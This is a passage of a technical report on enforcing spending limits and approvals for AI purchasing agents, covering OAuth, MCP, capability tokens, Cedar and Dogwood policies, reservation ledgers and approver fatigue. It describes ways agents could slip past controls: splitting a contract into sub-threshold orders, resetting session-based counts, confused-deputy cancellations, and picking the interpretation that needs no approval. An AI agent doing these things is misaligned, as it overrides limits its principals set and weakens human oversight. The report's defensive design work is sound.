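*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) adds a field called `authorization_details`, which carries structured data instead of a label. The field is meant for requests such as permission to transfer 45 euros to Merchant A, according to a late draft of the standard (IETF, 2022). The draft's worked example has separate fields for the type of request, the currency, the amount, and the payee's name and account.

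A second extension, Jones, Nadalin and colleagues' *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), records who is acting for whom. It lets software trade one token for another at the authorization server. According to the software vendor Descope, the new token represents the director alone if the software sends only the director's token, but can identify both the director and the agent if the software also sends a token for the agent. The first case is impersonation, which has the same faults as a borrowed login.

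With both extensions, the purchasing agent's token might contain the following. The company has defined the `service_order` type itself.

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "purchasing-system",
  "iat": 1803978000,
  "exp": 1804010400,
  "client_id": "purchasing-app",
  "sub": "person-7f3a",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-51c9" },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "service_order",
    "actions": ["create"],
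    "currency": "USD",
    "maxTotalCents": 500000,
    "vendorStatus": "approved",
    "grant": "grant-2208"
  }]
}
```

The authorization server (`iss`) issued this token for the purchasing system (`aud`) at 9 a.m. on March 2, 2027, and it expires at 6 p.m. The long numbers count seconds since the start of 1970. The director is `sub`, and the agent acting for the director is `act.sub`. The authorization server signs the whole token, so the agent can't change $5,000 to $50,000 without invalidating the signature.

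The `client_id` field identifies the registered software, not the individual agent. If ten agents run on one purchasing application, they may all share a `client_id`. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) says that existing standards offer no consistent way to represent such relationships, so companies rely on their own conventions. The draft would give the software, the authorizing person and the actor one fixed field each.

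Even that leaves out the requester. If an assistant asks the agent to order a translation, the director authorized the agent, but the assistant made the request. The assistant's name belongs in the order record because the matrix's rule against approving one's own request depends on knowing who made it.

The structured fields also need agreed meanings. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) notes that RFC 9396 provides no standard description of each type, so programs depend on separate agreements about what to send. The purchasing system and the authorization server must both treat `maxTotalCents` as including taxes and renewals, as the clean table requires. If one counts only the first year, checking the signature won't reveal the mistake.

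Some terms of the grant still don't fit in a token. The token can require an approved vendor, but the purchasing system has to look up whether this vendor is approved today. A token issued at 9 a.m. also can't contain what the agent will have spent by 3 p.m. The ban on sub-delegation is easier to encode, because another agent would need its own token. Token exchange also allows a `may_act` field that lists in advance who may exchange a token, and the authorization server can refuse everyone else.

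### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), which sets the current access rules, makes authorization optional, so a tool server can comply even if anyone on the internet can call it without logging in. The software vendor Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026) reports that a May 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live remote servers, 40.55% of which exposed tools without authentication. The figure doesn't show how many of those tools could spend money.

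Servers that use authorization over the web should follow OAuth. The client (the agent's software) must state which server it wants a token for, and the server must reject any token meant for a different one. An agent therefore can't use a token for the company calendar to create an order, even if the same authorization server issues tokens for both the calendar and the ordering system. The server must not pass the client's token on to other systems. Programs that run on the user's machine and communicate directly rather than over the web get their credentials from their local environment instead, which could mean a password in a configuration file.

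The Model Context Protocol doesn't specify how the authorization server works or define what any scope permits. A server can check every token correctly and still accept a $4 million order from an agent with the `orders:write` scope. The company has to add its own step to check orders against the matrix.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol puts the tool's name in a header of each web request, so a gateway can check it without reading the message body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A gateway could use the header to keep a purchasing agent away from a tool that releases payments. But the header doesn't include the tool's inputs, so the gateway still has to read the body to tell a $4,800 order from a $48,000 one.

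MCP also has a procedure, called step-up authorization, for an agent whose token lacks the scopes a request needs. The server refuses the request and lists the required scopes, and the client asks for a new token. The server may choose the scopes based on the request's details, so it could require `orders:write:large` for a $9,600 subscription. This resembles escalation under a matrix, with two differences. The person who agrees to the larger scope is normally the one who authorized the agent, not an independent approver. The new token also isn't limited to the order that prompted it, so a director who meant to allow one $9,600 subscription might have allowed every large order until the token expires.

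### Credentials that a holder can only narrow

In OAuth, an agent must ask the authorization server for a weaker token to give a helper part of its authority. Some newer credentials, which security engineers call capabilities, let the agent make the weaker credential itself. The agent adds a signed restriction to its own credential and passes the result to the helper, which can add further restrictions but can't remove any.

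Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, describes one such system, the Agent Identity Protocol, and follows a delegation through two steps:

1. A person's system issues a token to a coordinating agent. The token allows searching and email, sets a budget of 500 cents, permits up to three further delegations and expires after 30 minutes.
2. The coordinating agent hires a research agent. It adds a block to the token that allows only searching, lowers the budget to 100 cents and states the purpose, a query about climate policy. It signs the block with its own key.

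When the research agent calls a search service, the service checks both signatures and both sets of restrictions. It can do this without contacting an authorization server, although it may need to fetch the issuer's public key. If the research agent tries to send an email, the service refuses. If the coordinating agent had written 900 cents in the second block, the token would have failed the check, whereas a policy engine that applies the intersection rule would have used the lower figure, 500. Neither method lets the agent spend more than 500 cents, but a failed check makes the faulty delegation easier to notice.

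Prakash tried six kinds of attack, such as forging a token or widening its permissions, 100 times each, and the protocol rejected all 600 attempts. Repeating the same attack adds little evidence, so this is closer to passing six tests than 600. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds. They did not stop delegations beyond the permitted depth or delegations with no stated purpose, which break rules that the protocol itself introduces. The checks add negligible delay, taking 2.35 milliseconds out of about 2.7 seconds in a trial with two language-model calls.

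Prakash defines the budget as a ceiling for each token, not a running balance. When an agent uses the token, the verifier checks only that the stated budget isn't negative, and it doesn't add up earlier spending. The coordinating agent, with a budget of 500 cents, could give ten helpers 100 cents each, and all ten tokens would be valid. A purchasing agent with a $5,000 token could likewise place ten orders of $4,800. Agents can record their spending in a final block, but by default those figures are self-reported. Prakash leaves enforcing totals to the software that runs the agents, which can do this with a spending ledger.

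Narrowing credentials also fit badly with the "no sub-delegation" line in the director's grant. Prakash's tokens can limit the number of delegations, but Zagidulin and Caballero regard a ban as a mistake because an agent that can't delegate openly can still place orders on another agent's behalf or share its key, and the second agent then won't appear in the log. They have a point about logs, but a company may still want the ban because it makes the director's agent answerable for every order under its name, and because the director may have no right to pass the authority further. Where the company permits sub-delegation, a narrower token is better than a shared one.

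### How the approaches compare

Zagidulin and Caballero compare OAuth and Cedar with several other designs. AuthZEN is a standard format for an enforcement point to request decisions from a policy engine, whatever language the engine's rules are written in. Authorization Capabilities (zCaps) and User-Controlled Authorization Networks (UCANs) are narrowing credentials that work much like the tokens above. The working group behind the review agreed on its text on November 17, 2026, but the Foundation's steering committee has not yet approved it.

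| | OAuth | Cedar | AuthZEN | zCaps and UCANs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing a delegation | Only through the authorization server | Partial: prohibitions reduce authority, but the engine doesn't compare one grant with another | No | Yes, at every step |
| Telling the agent from whoever is responsible for it | Yes, if the software has its own key; weaker with a shared secret | Yes, but without signed proof | Partial, with a draft extension | Partial: each step has a signature, but the identifiers don't show who is an agent |
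| Revocation by someone in the chain | Partial | Partial: an administrator does it | Partial: a draft covers approvals only | Yes |
| Use between organizations | Yes | Partial: each organization keeps its own policies | No | Yes |

The narrowing credentials handle delegation best, but their designers have paid less attention to policy. zCaps have a place for extra conditions, but nobody uses it, and UCANs have a syntax for conditions but no shared vocabulary. KYA-OS comes closer to encoding a matrix. It adds a standard condition called `MaxAmount`, a limit in a named currency that no later delegation may exceed, and it identifies the person or organization responsible for the agent. KYA-OS is itself a specification from the Foundation's Trusted AI Agents Working Group.

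The ratings depend heavily on what the reviewers chose to measure. Their revocation test is whether someone in the chain can withdraw the authority, which matters a great deal when strangers delegate to one another. A finance director is more likely to want an administrator who can stop every agent in the company at once. Cedar scores only "partial" on the revocation test, but the review notes that a change to its policies takes effect at the next check, with no issued tokens to revoke. That is arguably the better kind of revocation for a matrix inside one company.

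### The confused deputy

Zagidulin and Caballero raise a more fundamental objection, which is that Cedar and AuthZEN both base decisions on who is asking. This exposes them to the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own permissions on something another party has chosen.

Suppose an agent may cancel orders for every department, and a marketing employee asks it to cancel order 4471, the laboratory's $30,000 centrifuge. The engine checks only whether the agent may cancel the order, so the cancellation goes through, even though the employee could not have cancelled the order directly. The result is the same whether the employee mistyped the number or meant to cancel the laboratory's order.

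With capabilities, the employee would have to give the agent a credential for the particular order. The employee has credentials only for marketing's orders, so the agent would have none for the centrifuge. As Zagidulin and Caballero acknowledge, the protection is only as precise as the credential. If the agent also held a credential that covered all orders, the problem would return.

Someone who prefers a central check can reply that the engine was missing a fact. If people and orders both have a business unit on record, one more Cedar rule prevents the mistake:

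```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"cancel", resource)
unless { context.askedBy.unit == resource.unit };
```

The enforcement point must take `askedBy` from the employee's login, not from the agent. Zagidulin and Caballero would call this a patch for one case. They are right that a programmer has to think of every such case, because the protection isn't part of the design, as it is with capabilities.

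A central check also suits companies because requests often go to someone with more authority than the person asking. For example, an assistant who can't approve a contract sends it to a director who can. A chain of narrowing credentials passes authority only downwards, so it handles this kind of escalation poorly. AAuth, a draft protocol by a co-author of OAuth, rejects strict narrowing for a similar reason. When one agent calls another, each holds its own grant, and a central server judges the request against the current task. The draft describes this as more flexible than requiring each permission to fit inside the previous one, but a badly configured server could approve too much.

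Neither approach stops an agent from misusing authority it has. Bucci's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* describes a newer form of this problem, in which crafted text redirects an agent without breaking any access rule.

For purchases in a company's own system, the central check seems the better choice, if it also considers who made the request. The limits, vendor list and approvals are already in the company's records, and the engine needs them anyway. Capabilities are more useful when someone else's system does the checking and can't query those records. The two also combine well. Zagidulin and Caballero suggest that a chain of credentials carry the authority while the receiving system's own policy engine evaluates the conditions.

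### A limit lowered at noon

The token above is valid from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. At noon, the director notices duplicate orders and cuts the agent's limit from $5,000 to $2,000. At 3 p.m., the agent tries to order a $4,800 translation. Its token has a valid signature, is meant for the purchasing system and still contains the old limit. Whether the purchasing system allows the order depends on whether it uses the limit in the token or looks up the current one.

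| Source of the limit | The $4,800 order at 3 p.m. | When the new limit takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Allow | 6 p.m. |
| A token that lasts 15 minutes | Deny | By 12:15 p.m. |
| The token, after asking the authorization server whether it is still valid | Deny only if someone has revoked it | When someone revokes it |
| A copy of the grants, updated every five minutes | Deny | By 12:05 p.m. |
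| The current grant record | Deny | Noon |

Bucci describes the general fault as checking authority when a system issues a credential instead of when the agent acts. Revoking the token doesn't necessarily help. According to Zagidulin and Caballero, a system that verifies signed OAuth tokens by itself keeps accepting a revoked token until it expires.

Short-lived tokens limit the damage without requiring a lookup for every order. The software can renew them with a refresh token, so the director doesn't have to log in again. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the July revision of MCP clarifies how clients ask for refresh tokens, partly because agents' tasks can run for a long time. The authorization server must read the current grant at each renewal; otherwise it will keep issuing new tokens with the old limit.

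But 15 minutes is a long time for a program that can place an order every few seconds. The purchasing system already looks up the vendor's status and the month's spending, so looking up the limit as well adds almost no work. The company should divide the facts as follows.

| Fact | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| The agent, the director, the grant's number, the intended system and the token's expiry | Token |
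| Limit per order | Both, and the lower figure applies |
| The grant's status and end date | Lookup |
| The director's current office and its limit | Lookup |
| Vendor status, spending so far this month and approvals | Lookup |

The limit per order appears in both places because the token's copy guards against errors in the other copy. If someone mistypes the new limit as $20,000 instead of $2,000, the existing token still limits the agent to $5,000 per order until 6 p.m. A deliberate increase also has to wait for a new token. Until then, at worst, a director has to approve an order the agent could have placed alone under the new limit.

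Even with a lookup, the engine might allow an order a fraction of a second before the director saves the change. The company can treat the engine's decision as final and log the time and the version of the grant it used, to avoid later disputes about which limit applied. A lookup also fails if nobody updates the record. If the project that needed the translation ended at noon but the grant is unchanged, the agent may still order the translation.

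A bank or supplier can't look up the company's grants, so it needs something like a signed confirmation of each order, which could replace a public register. RFC 9396 has the fields for such a confirmation. The company's engine can check the current limits and then issue a token for one payment, with the exact amount and the payee's account, valid for a few minutes. The bank must reject a token that has already been used. If the director cuts the agent's limit, only payments that the engine allowed in the previous few minutes can still exceed it.

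## Enforcing totals and obtaining valid approvals

The director's grant limits the purchasing agent to $5,000 per order and $20,000 per calendar month. The Cedar rules above check only the per-order limit, because Cedar decides each request without a record of earlier ones. That leaves the company open to splitting, the practice of dividing one commitment into smaller ones that each fall below a threshold.

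### One contract in five orders

Suppose the marketing department wants a $24,000 website redesign from an approved vendor. Under the clean table, a director or the finance director must approve the contract. The agent instead places five orders of $4,800 each.

| Order | Amount | Within the $5,000 limit | Total for March | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,800 | Yes | $4,800 | The agent places it |
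| 2 | $4,800 | Yes | $9,600 | The agent places it |
| 3 | $4,800 | Yes | $14,400 | The agent places it |
| 4 | $4,800 | Yes | $19,200 | The agent places it |
| 5 | $4,800 | Yes | $24,000 | Over the monthly cap, so it goes to the director |

The monthly cap stops only the fifth order. By then the agent has spent $19,200 on a contract that needed a director's approval, and the director, who learns of it only then, can either approve the rest or accept an incomplete website. If the agent instead places three of the orders on March 31 and two on April 1, the monthly totals are $14,400 and $9,600, and the cap stops none of them.

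An agent can split a purchase without intending to deceive. If a vendor quotes separately for five stages of work, the agent may turn each quote into an order. Or the agent may propose the whole contract, wait two days for a director on leave to approve it, and then split it as another way to finish the task.

### Adding up by vendor and purpose

The matrix sets its thresholds for contracts, but the engine checks orders. To compare like with like, the company has to add together the orders that belong to one contract. No field in an order reliably identifies the contract, so the company needs a substitute, such as the same vendor and the same purpose within 90 days. The test for an agent acting alone is then:

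`a + p ≤ L`

Here *a* is the new order's total, *p* is the total of earlier orders from that vendor for that purpose over the previous 90 days, and *L* is the $5,000 limit. The first redesign order, for $4,800, passes. The second brings the sum to $9,600 and goes to an approver, so the company has committed $4,800 on the agent's authority alone instead of $19,200. If several agents buy for the company, *p* should include all their orders so that two agents can't split a purchase to avoid the limit.

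The approver's limit has to apply to the same sum. If it applied only to the latest $4,800 order, a manager with a $10,000 limit could approve the remaining orders one after another. When the limit applies to the combined total, the manager may approve the second order, but the third brings the total to $14,400 and needs a director's approval.

The company can choose which orders to join, and each choice misses some splits and joins some unrelated orders.

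| Orders added together | Splits it misses | Unrelated orders it joins |
|---|---|---|
| Same vendor and purpose | Orders spread over several vendors, or labelled with different purposes | Two departments' translations by the same agency |
| Same vendor | Orders spread over several vendors | A brochure and a training course from the same agency |
| Same purpose | Orders labelled with different purposes | Two departments' translations by different agencies |

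The agent should not write the purpose itself, because "homepage design" and "mobile layout" would then count as two purposes. A project code entered by the requesting employee is better, although an employee who wants to avoid needing a director's approval can still enter two codes.

This test can wrongly combine unrelated orders. Suppose engineering needs a $3,000 translation of a product manual, and a month later the legal team needs a $2,600 translation of a lease from the same agency. If both count as "translation", the second order brings the total to $5,600 and goes to an approver, even though nobody split a purchase. Weekly window cleaning at $450 crosses the limit on the twelfth order. That escalation is arguably right, because the cleaning is one continuing contract. A director can approve a standing order for it once, with its own annual ceiling, and the company can count later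 orders against that ceiling instead.

It makes sense to join too many orders rather than too few, as long as approvers can keep up. An approver can deal with a wrong join in a minute or two, but an agent can bypass a director if a split is missed.

### What Dogwood adds to Cedar

In August 2026, Amazon released Dogwood, an open-source policy language that can express rules about sequences of actions. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that a Dogwood rule may have a `when temporal` clause, which refers to earlier actions in the same session. The clause can require that something happened within a certain period, or that nothing has happened since some event. It can also count events and add up their amounts.

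This rule applies the vendor-and-purpose test to an agent that creates orders through a tool called `create_order`:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"create_order",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  exists (spent: Long). (
    (sum cents for (cents: Long), (t: Timepoint). where (
      formerly within 24h (
        AgentCore::Action::"create_order"::request{
          eventResource: resource,
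          input.vendor: context.input.vendor,
          input.project: context.input.project,
          input.totalCents: cents
        } && tp(t)
      )
    )) == spent && spent <= 500000
  )
};
```

The clause beginning `formerly within 24h` selects the past day's orders for the same vendor and project, including the new one, and `sum` adds their totals. The `tp(t)` term marks each order's place in the history, so two orders of $4,800 are counted separately. The rule permits the first redesign order, which brings the sum to 480,000 cents, but does not apply to the second, which brings the sum to 960,000.

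This rule has to replace the earlier permission for small orders. If both stayed in force, the older one would still allow every $4,800 order, because a request needs only one matching permission. The sample policies in AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) have this fault. They are meant to limit a bank's trading agent to $60,000 per session, but the cap and the approval rule for large trades are separate permissions. The approval rule permits any trade below $25,000, so small trades could continue after the total had passed $60,000. The cap also adds up a field from the agent's price lookups instead of its trades.

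AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* recommends using prohibitions to enforce caps, which avoids the problem of competing permissions. In the purchasing example, though, a prohibition would also block director-approved orders unless it made an exception for them.

Dogwood has drawbacks that Cedar does not. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* reports that Cedar's automated analysis tools do not work on temporal conditions, and that evaluation can slow down as the history grows. The open-source interpreter is meant for experiments, not production, so for now a company would use Dogwood through Amazon's service.

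### Where a session's history ends

Amazon's service keeps a separate history for each session, and the caller chooses the session's identifier. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns that a caller can reset a count by starting a new session, so such a limit won't stop a determined caller. The limit can also fail when nobody is trying to evade it. If the agent's software opens a new session for each task, each redesign order may be the only one in its session's history, in which case the rule above permits all five.

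The enforcement point, rather than the agent, can choose the identifier and keep it the same all day. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* suggests one lasting session per user for daily budgets. But no condition can look back more than 24 hours, so the service cannot track a monthly or 90-day total. An agent that placed one redesign order every 25 hours would pass the check each time.

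The service also ties each session to the caller's identity, so two agents have separate totals even if they use the same identifier. When someone adds or updates a temporal policy, AWS ends the open sessions, and new ones start with an empty history. Correcting a rule at noon would therefore erase the morning's spending from the total.

AWS acknowledges the main gap, which is that a limit across all of a customer's simultaneous sessions, such as ten transfers a day, can't be enforced however it is worded. The time windows are also rolling, while the director's $20,000 cap resets on the first of the month. InfoQ reports that calendar-based windows are on Dogwood's roadmap.

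Within those limits, Dogwood is useful for enforcing the order of steps in a single task. For example, a company could require the agent to obtain two quotations before it creates an order.

A monthly cap needs a ledger outside the service, a database that records the grant, vendor, purpose, amount and date of each agent order. According to InfoQ, Dogwood internally computes an answer from the history and passes it to Cedar as one more fact about the request. An enforcement point can do the same with the ledger. It looks up the month's total and the total for the vendor and purpose, then passes both to Cedar, where the ordinary permission for small orders compares them with the limits. The company can then still use Cedar's analysis tools.

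The policy has to specify whether orders that a person approved count toward the agent's monthly cap. The director's grant counts all the agent's orders, so a single approved $24,000 redesign would prevent the agent from buying anything without approval until the next month. The cap is meant to limit the damage from unsupervised mistakes, so counting only the orders that the agent places without approval seems to fit its purpose better.

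### Two payments at once

Even a complete ledger can fail to enforce a cap if new requests arrive before earlier ones finish. In an Amazon example recounted by InfoQ, an agent sends three $2,000 transfers under a $5,000 cap before any of them has finished. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because it finds none to count, while a rule that adds up requests stops the third.

The remedy is to set the money aside before authorizing the payment. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that does this. Five executives of ChainIT, the company that designed the protocol, wrote the paper. It reports no trial or measurements and illustrates the protocol with an imaginary company, Acme. Jane, Acme's finance director, lets a procurement agent pay approved cloud vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. Two $4,000 payment requests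 arrive simultaneously when only $5,000 of the monthly limit remains.

If the software reads the balance for both payments before recording either one, both appear to fit within it, and the agent overspends by $3,000. ChainIT's design uses a reservation ledger that handles the requests one at a time.

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both payments arrive | $20,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
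| The ledger reserves $4,000 for payment A | $20,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Payment B asks for $4,000, and the ledger refuses | $20,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Payment A succeeds, and the ledger confirms the reservation | $24,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Or payment A fails, and the ledger releases the reservation | $20,000 | $0 | $5,000 |

The ledger must compare the amount with the balance and record the reservation in a single step. An ordinary database can do this:

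```
UPDATE grants
SET reserved = reserved + 400000
WHERE id = 'acme-procurement'
  AND spent + reserved + 400000 <= monthly_limit;
```

If the command changes one row, the money is reserved and the payment can proceed. If it changes none, too little remains. A company that also limits totals by vendor and purpose has to reserve against both totals together and undo one reservation if the other fails.

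If the bank doesn't reply, Blackburn and colleagues require the software to check with the bank what happened before submitting anything again. The $4,000 should stay reserved in the meantime. Releasing it too early would bring back the original problem, because payment B could use the money and both payments might settle.

Reservations also tie up money for payments that are never made. ChainIT's protocol reserves the amount before requesting approval, so that no other payment can use the money in the meantime. If a director takes three days to reject a payment, the agent can't spend that money during those three days. An expiry time limits how long the money is held. For a purchasing agent, a day is probably long enough, since the agent can always propose the order again.

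### What makes an approval valid

An order that exceeds the agent's limits needs a person's approval. That approval is valid only if the person has enough authority, did not make the request themselves, and saw the same transaction that the company carries out.

In the Acme scenario, the agent proposes a $50,000 payment to a new vendor. Jane may approve payments up to $100,000, but anything above $25,000 also needs a second approver. The protocol takes the payment through these steps:

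1. The software writes out the payment in a fixed format, including the payee, bank account, amount, currency and purpose. From this it computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if any of the details change.
2. It checks the payment against the company's rules and finds that it needs two approvals.
3. The ledger provisionally reserves $50,000.
4. Jane and the second approver each sign in, see the details and approve the fingerprint.
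5. The software checks the rules again, in case anything has changed while the payment was waiting.
6. It issues a single-use credential for this payment, valid for minutes at most.
7. The payment system computes the fingerprint again from the instruction it is about to send. It pays only if the two match.

Suppose a fraudster poses as the vendor and persuades someone to change the bank account after Jane has approved the payment. The new account produces a different fingerprint, so Jane's approval no longer applies and the process starts again. Without the fingerprint, the payment system would find an approved payment of $50,000 to the right vendor and send the money to the wrong account. The fingerprint doesn't help if the false account was already on the invoice Jane approved. Blackburn and colleagues list deceived approvers among the remaining risks.

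The format has to be exact because if one system writes `50000` and another writes `50,000.00`, the fingerprints differ and a valid approval fails. Missing fields are more dangerous. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Policy Engines*, tested a similar check, which ties a decision to one exact action. A later review found that the check might still accept an otherwise valid payment with a required field removed. Their separate reference program had the same defect, so comparing the two had not revealed it. The software should refuse to compute a fingerprint when a field is missing.

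The Cedar rules already ignore an approval from an office whose limit is too low. The engine should look up the approver's office again just before the payment, because a finance director who approved on Monday may have left by Wednesday.

ChainIT requires the approver to have their own authority for the transaction, but a director with that authority might also have requested the purchase, so a separate rule is needed to keep the approver independent. The Cedar rule against approving one's own request does this. Jane also issued the agent's grant, which seems acceptable as long as someone else requested the payment. Where the matrix requires two approvers, the software must check that they are different people. AWS warns that Dogwood's `count` returns the number of approvals rather than the number of different approvers, so one director who approved twice could satisfy a rule that requires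 two approvers.

Each approval should cover one transaction. Amazon's examples show how easily a rule can get this half right.

| Rule | Tied to the transaction | Used up after one transaction |
|---|---|---|
| A large trade needs an approval since the last trade (AWS) | No, any large trade qualifies | Yes |
| A sale of shares needs an approval for that stock and quantity within the past hour (AWS) | Yes | No, the agent could repeat the sale |

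Under the rule for large trades, an approval for $30,000 of one stock could release $300,000 of another. The rule also counts an approval as used only after a trade finishes, so two trades sent together might both use it. The ledger can prevent both problems by storing the fingerprint with each approval and marking the approval as used in the same step that confirms the order for execution.

An approval also doesn't widen the agent grant, because it is a decision about a single payment. After Jane approves the $50,000 payment, the agent's limit is still $5,000, so its next $6,000 proposal must go to a person. If Jane approves the same kind of payment every week, she can deliberately authorize future ones by amending the grant or setting up a standing order.

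A director can still approve ten laptop orders at once, provided the approval lists each order's fingerprint. Blackburn and colleagues reject batch approvals that are not tied to the individual payments, because an eleventh order could be added unnoticed.

### How many approvals people can handle

These checks ensure that the right person approved the right transaction, but not that the person thought about it. Whether approvers think about each request depends partly on how many the company sends them.

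Suppose a company's agents propose 400 orders a day. Of these, 280 are for up to $1,000, 100 are for more than $1,000 and up to $5,000, and 20 are larger. Suppose also that the vendor-and-purpose test escalates one in twenty of the orders that agents could otherwise place alone, and that an approver spends two minutes on each request.

| Agents' limit per order | Orders over the limit | Joined orders | Requests a day | Time |
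|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 20 | 19 | 39 | 1 hour 18 minutes |
| $1,000 | 120 | 14 | 134 | 4 hours 28 minutes |

At the lower limit, reviewing requests properly would take a director four and a half hours a day, more than half the working day. The director would probably spend ten seconds on each request instead, so the lower limit may be less safe than it looks. At the higher limit, the vendor-and-purpose test almost doubles the number of requests, which is a good reason to define purposes narrowly and use standing orders.

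Studies of how people respond to agents' permission requests suggest that many approve too readily. The largest is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about the company's coding agent. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If purchasing approvals followed the same pattern, the director would review most of the 134 daily requests after becoming much less likely to refuse a dangerous one.

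Purchasing may well be different, because the testers were not working on their own projects and a finance director who answers for a budget has more reason to read carefully. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But its figures from real use are consistent with the test results. Users approve 97% of permission requests, though most of those are probably harmless. When the agent presents a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time. This suggests asking the director to approve the $24,000 redesign once, as a contract, instead of approving five separate orders.

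Sending fewer requests may not be enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a study in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and asked the participant about the rest. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for kinds of action such as spending money.

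| Design | Average requests per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Lounge pass approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| Model decides or asks | 10.0 | 46.1% | 38.6% |
| Own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 61.3% |

The people who set their own rules received fewer requests than those who were asked to approve every action, but they approved a larger share of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent was waiting for an answer. The comparison is imperfect because this group saw only the actions their rules required them to approve, and Yan assigned later recruits only to this group. No real money was involved, and some participants may have approved a lounge pass because they liked the idea of having one.

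The model's result is perhaps more useful to a company. The model correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to people, who then wrongly approved almost half of them. A matrix should therefore deny actions outright where it can, such as orders involving suspended vendors, and escalate only orders that an approver might reasonably accept or reject.

People who receive too many approval requests may also stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files.

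This 2026 study found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command without making its effect clear. A director can similarly make approval automatic by telling an assistant to approve everything below $10,000.

Approvers may also disagree about what is risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 actions by coding agents and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper also models reviewer fatigue and argues that a system that sends reviewers five hundred requests a day can be less safe than one that sends five. This argument rests on a calculation, not an experiment on people, but it is consistent with Anthropic's results.

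The information in an approval request matters, as does the number of requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested approvals of actions that are harmless alone but complete something forbidden, which is how splitting works. Most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from giving reviewers the relevant history. Adding a summary of the consequence seemed to reduce unsafe approvals further and speed up decisions, although the size of this effect is very uncertain. Reviewers with the summary also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests.

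An approval request for the third redesign order that reads "Website services, $4,800" makes it easy for the director to approve without looking closely. A better request would read "Third order from this vendor for the redesign, $14,400 so far" and link to the earlier orders. The enforcement point should take these figures from the ledger, not from the agent, because a director who trusts a wrong summary may be worse off than one who has no summary.

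## Ambiguous instructions and terms that need judgment

The agent translates an employee's loosely worded instruction into a structured request, such as a $4,800 order for services from Acme, which the policy engine then checks. If the agent misreads the instruction, the request can contain only correct figures and satisfy every rule in the matrix without being what the employee asked for.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents on blockchains, describes the same weakness in payment authorization, which validates a transaction on submission but relies on whatever generated it being trustworthy. Authorization depends heavily on that trust when an agent acts on office instructions, which can be ambiguous. *Toward a Science of Intent* points out that "notify the customer" may mean drafting a message, sending it, logging it or asking permission to send it. An agent may have authority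 for only some of these.

### One instruction, six orders

Suppose in March 2027 a marketing manager tells the purchasing agent to "renew the Acme contract and sort out the extra seats". The clean table and the director's grant from the earlier example apply, so the agent may order up to $5,000 of services on its own.

Acme is an approved vendor with two contracts. One covers 40 seats (user accounts) in an online design tool at $120 per seat a year, and it ends on March 31. Although it covers only 40 seats, 55 employees have accounts. The other covers 60 training course places a year at $500 each. All prices include tax, and each renewal would be a new contract with no option to extend.

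| What the manager may mean | Total value | What the matrix requires |
|---|---|---|
| Renew the tool for a year for 40 people and drop the other 15 | $4,800 | Nothing more, so the agent may place the order |
| Renew the tool for a year for all 55 people | $6,600 | A manager, a director or the finance director |
| Take Acme's three-year offer of $110 per seat a year for 55 people | $18,150 | A director or the finance director |
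| Renew the training contract with 15 extra places on the courses | $37,500 | A director or the finance director |
| Move to a company-wide plan at $20,000 a year for three years | $60,000 | The finance director and the general counsel |
| Renew 40 seats and let Acme bill for any others as people use them | No maximum | Refusal until someone negotiates a cap |

A colleague would probably guess the second meaning, or ask. The engine would evaluate any of the six orders correctly, but it receives only the one the agent chose. The $4,800 order is the quickest for the agent to complete because it needs no approval. If the manager meant the $6,600 order, 15 people will lose their design tool on April 1, and the log will show a valid purchase.

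The rule against splitting helps a little. If the agent orders 40 seats and then another 15, the second order brings the total for that vendor and purpose to $6,600, so an approver sees it. But no rule in the matrix detects when an agent buys too few seats.

Some sensible advice about permissions can even make this mistake more likely. Zhou and Zhang recommend that an agent first look for a plan that its current grant already covers:

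`A(π) ⊆ G`

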